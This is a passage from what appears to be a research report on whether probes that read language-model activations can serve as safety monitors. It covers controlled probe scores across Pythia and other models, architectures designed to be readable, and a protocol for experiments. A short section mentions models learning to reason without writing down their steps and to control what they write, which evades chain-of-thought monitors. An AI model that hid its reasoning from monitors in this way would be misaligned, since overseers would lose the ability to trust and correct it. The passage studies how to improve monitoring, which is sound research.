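4. On held-out text, rank the tokens by probe score and by loss. Correlate the two rankings after removing what confidence and vector length explain of each.

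The result is a partial correlation. With s for the probe score, ℓ for the loss, c for a single control such as confidence, and r for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, it is

partial correlation = (r_sℓ − r_sc r_ℓc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ℓc²))

Suppose the probe score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with confidence, and the loss has a correlation of −0.7 with confidence. Controlling for confidence reduces the correlation between the score and the loss to 0.08/0.57, or 0.14, so most of the apparent signal came from confidence.

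In GPT-2 Small, the two controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across 14 models from six families, the drop averaged 60.3%, ranging from 44% to 76%. These results are for probes that predict a model's errors, which confidence also predicts well. A probe for harmful requests may overlap with confidence much less.

The controls also omit some information available from the output, such as entropy, which depends on all the output probabilities rather than only the highest. Adding entropy as a control lowered the score to 0.211 in GPT-2 Small, and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-7B. A monitor with access to the output probabilities can compute entropy without reading activations, so the standard score overstates what the probe adds.

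Carmichael also used a stricter control, a small neural network that predicts the loss from the last layer's activations. With this control added to those for confidence and vector length, GPT-2 Small still scored 0.140 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.137. The middle layers therefore contained some information about errors that this network didn't find in the last layer.

### Pythia models with the same activation function

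The Pythia models suit this test because they share their training text, tokenizer and general training method. They all use GELU. The table shows observability at each model's best layer, averaged over seven probes, with and without the last-layer control. "Deduplicated" marks a version trained on text without repeated documents.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Observability | With last-layer control |
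|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| **410M** | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | **0.105** | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| **1.4B** | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | **0.106** | 0.003 |
| **1.4B, deduplicated** | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | **0.100** | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

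The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the others score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the 1B model scores higher than both the 410M and 1.4B models. No other layer in those two models did much better. On a separate test set, nonlinear probes raised the 410M model's score only from 0.126 to 0.139 and the 1.4B model's only from 0.129 to 0.172.

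Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to zero in the 1.4B model, so its score of 0.106 reflects a weak but real signal. Too little probe training data can also produce a low score. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, observability stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per dimension of the stream, then rose to 0.215 with 600 and 0.248 with 1,000. Repeated probes scored close together even when the data was inadequate, so consistent scores don't show that there was enough data. Carmichael reports that the low-scoring Pythia models stayed low with ample data.

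The evidence that this particular shape causes the low scores is weaker. These are the only Pythia models with 24 layers and the only ones with 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and head count. Coincidence is also possible. Of the 28 pairs among the eight model sizes, two share both counts (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B), so if shape had no effect, the two lowest scores would fall on one of those pairs about 7% of the time. The deduplicated model makes coincidence less likely, but it has the same architecture as the 1.4B model and nearly the same training data.

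GPT-2 Medium has the same number of layers and heads, the same width, and the same activation function (GELU) as Pythia 410M, but its observability is 0.290. A model with this shape can therefore score high under at least one training method.

### How the scores changed during training

Carmichael repeated the test on saved versions of Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have the same width. The table shows seven of the ten checkpoints.

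| Training step | 1B perplexity | 1B observability | 1.4B perplexity | 1.4B observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 136.3 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

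Both models started with high scores, so the 1.4B model could represent the signal in a readable form. Both scores fell to about 0.13 at step 16,000. The 1B model's score then recovered, while the 1.4B model's score recovered briefly and fell again as its perplexity improved. The paper concludes that training erased the signal in the 1.4B model's architecture but preserved it in the 1B model's.

The gap depends heavily on which checkpoints are compared. At a perplexity of 20.6, the models scored 0.246 and 0.214, a difference of 0.03. At perplexities near 23, they scored 0.257 and 0.113, a difference of 0.14. Comparing the models at a single checkpoint could therefore show a small gap or a large one, even if their quality is matched.

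Repeating the probe with the language model held fixed measures how much the score depends on the probe's random start, not how much it varies between training runs. At the final checkpoint of the 1.4B model, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.006, much smaller than the changes between checkpoints. Running the same test on the ten versions of Pythia 160M and 410M from *PolyPythias* would show whether the gap between those sizes is larger than the variation between training runs.

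### Models with different training methods

Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, and both use SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Yet Mistral's observability score is 0.313 and Llama's is 0.093. A similar gap appears at about 3 billion parameters, where Qwen2.5 scores 0.263 and Llama 3.2 scores 0.091. These comparisons are observational, and the developers used different data, tokenizers and training methods, so they can't show which difference explains the gaps.

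Readability varies widely among models with the same activation function. The GELU models here score from 0.10 to 0.38 and the SwiGLU models from 0.09 to 0.31, so comparing one published model of each kind could make either function look better. The Pythia and Mistral–Llama results don't rule out an effect of the activation function, but an experiment has to hold many other things fixed to detect one.

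The text used to train the probe matters too. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.255 on other Wikipedia text and 0.191 on general web text. A probe trained on the web text scored −0.029, about the same as in Llama 3.2 3B. A researcher who trained probes only on web text would have found no difference between these two models.

A model that scores low for one target can still be readable for others. Bakker and Louizos transferred their portable probes between the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the average AUROC on trivia tasks was 94.0%. These probes didn't control for output confidence, so the result isn't directly comparable with observability. But it does show that a probe can extract useful information from a model with low observability.

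### How many additional errors the probe caught

Carmichael measured how many errors a probe caught that a monitor based on low confidence missed. In the language-modelling test, an error is any token with a loss above the median, so half of all tokens count as errors. When the probe and the confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, the probe caught 12% to 15% of the errors in six models without the confidence monitor also catching them.

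Much of that would happen by chance. A random ranking that flags 20% of tokens also flags about 20% of the errors. In GPT-2 Small, confidence had already flagged about a third of those, so the random ranking added only 13.0% of all errors. The probe added 14.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points more. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the probe added 10.8%, compared with 8.1% for the random ranking.

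The same kind of probe also flagged wrong answers on three question-answering tests. In seven of the nine combinations of model and test, at a 20% flag rate, the probe caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors that confidence missed. In the other two, it caught 4.1% and 6.6%. The paper summarizes this as about one error in eight. It doesn't calculate what a random ranking would catch on these tests, so the practical benefit is unclear.

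The probe did little better than chance on the models' confident, fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with an AUROC between 49.9% and 56.8%. Predicting unexpectedly high loss is therefore a poor substitute for detecting falsehood. The study didn't test deception or harmful compliance.

### Other designs intended to be readable

Changing the activation function is a small modification compared with some other proposals. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

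They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed part with its average activation. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines which quotation mark closes a string. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and encodes its type as a positive value for a double quote or a negative value for a single quote. An attention head then copies this value to the end of the string. A monitor that ignored negative values would miss the single quotes.

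*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also found many more explainable weights in sparse models than in dense ones. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect them to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learning maps between their activations. In two early tests, they changed one feature in the sparse model, transferred the change to the dense model, and shifted its output as expected. A sparse copy that covers only deception or refusal might be practical to train, but they haven't built one.

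*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer just before its output, which accounts for 4% of the parameters. Each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, concepts the model discovered without labels, and a remainder. The model scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

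Madsen and colleagues found that their four measures of interpretability improved with scale. Three of them measure properties that the training objective rewards directly, so their improvement is less surprising. The fourth, in which another language model judges whether a concept promotes related words, is more independent of that objective. None of these measures tests whether the model helps a monitor detect harmful behaviour.

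*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes placing dangerous capabilities in separate parts of the model. A general module would receive the prompt and send each token to other general modules or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and hacking. A monitor would read these routing choices and could raise an alarm when the model uses a virology module together with modules for deception or long-term planning.

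This signal would take little compute to read, but it is reliable only if the capabilities stay where the developer put them. Knowledge of virology could spread into a general module, or the model could combine harmless knowledge of chemistry and planning in a dangerous way. Later reinforcement learning could also move a skill elsewhere. Watts and Sokol suggest training a model to avoid a labelled expert and checking whether the skill disappears or moves. They haven't run this or any of their other proposed experiments.

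### Whether developers should invest in readable designs

The case for investment rests partly on doubts about the main alternative, reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity and some architectural changes help models reason without writing down their steps. It also finds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI used indirect measures, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

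Architecture may also limit any later monitor, since no probe can recover a signal that training has removed from the activations. Watts and Sokol argue that developers have invested little in this area, so a moderate amount of work could achieve a lot. Guide Labs' results suggest that, for at least one readable design, the overhead relative to an ordinary model doesn't increase as the model grows.

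The case against adopting a more easily monitored design is strongest when it requires training a new frontier model. A developer would have to pay for the training before knowing whether the design helps monitor deception or harmful compliance, because existing tests mostly use simpler targets. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, as SoLU's weaker result at 64 layers suggests. Competitors could also train models faster or sell better ones if they accept models that are harder to interpret.

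Changing the later stages of training may take fewer resources. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The stage needs no monitor or labels for harmful behaviour. Both text monitors and probes predicted unsafe responses better after it, including in models whose reasoning the researchers hadn't deliberately made harder to monitor.

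A sensible first step is to run controlled experiments with small models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that estimate, training six matched pairs of 410-million-parameter models, each model on Pythia's 300 billion tokens, would take about a seventh as much compute as training Guide Labs' single 8-billion-parameter model.

### A protocol for comparing two activation functions or normalizations

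1. Before training, write down the behaviour to detect, the labelling rule, the false-alarm rate and the smallest improvement worth having. For example, the goal might be to catch five more harmful requests per hundred at a 1% false-alarm rate.
2. Train at least six pairs of models. Within each pair, use the same data order and change only the activation function or normalization. Use a new random seed for each pair, and give both designs the same budget for tuning the learning rate. If one layer is gated, give it two-thirds as many neurons, since it has three weight matrices instead of two.
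3. Save regular checkpoints. Compare the designs after equal training and at equal held-out loss, using several late checkpoints each time. Report failed runs separately.
4. Read the residual stream at several depths, and choose the best layer for each model on validation data. Handle extreme tokens in the same way for both designs.
5. Fit a linear probe and a small nonlinear one to the same labelled examples. Add examples until the scores level off. Repeat with shuffled labels, which should give chance performance.
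6. Build a second monitor that uses only the output text, confidence and entropy. Add the probe's score to it and measure the improvement. As a stricter check, also give the second monitor the last layer's activations.
7. Test both monitors on new prompts, including a kind that was absent from the probe's training data. Run one test on identical texts and another on each model's own answers, because the models may behave differently.
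8. Calculate the difference in improvement for each pair. Count pairs, not tokens or repeated probes, as independent results. If the designs are equally readable, all six pairs will favour the same one only about once in 32 experiments.
9. Repeat the comparison with models several times larger before recommending the design for a large model.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The linear probe improves but the nonlinear one doesn't | The design makes existing information easier to read |
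| Both probes improve, but adding them to the output monitor doesn't help more | The extra information is already in the output |
| The advantage disappears at equal loss | The models differ in quality |
| The advantage appears only on familiar kinds of prompt | The probe depends on features of its training data |
| The pairs disagree about which design is better | Variation between training runs is as large as the design's effect |
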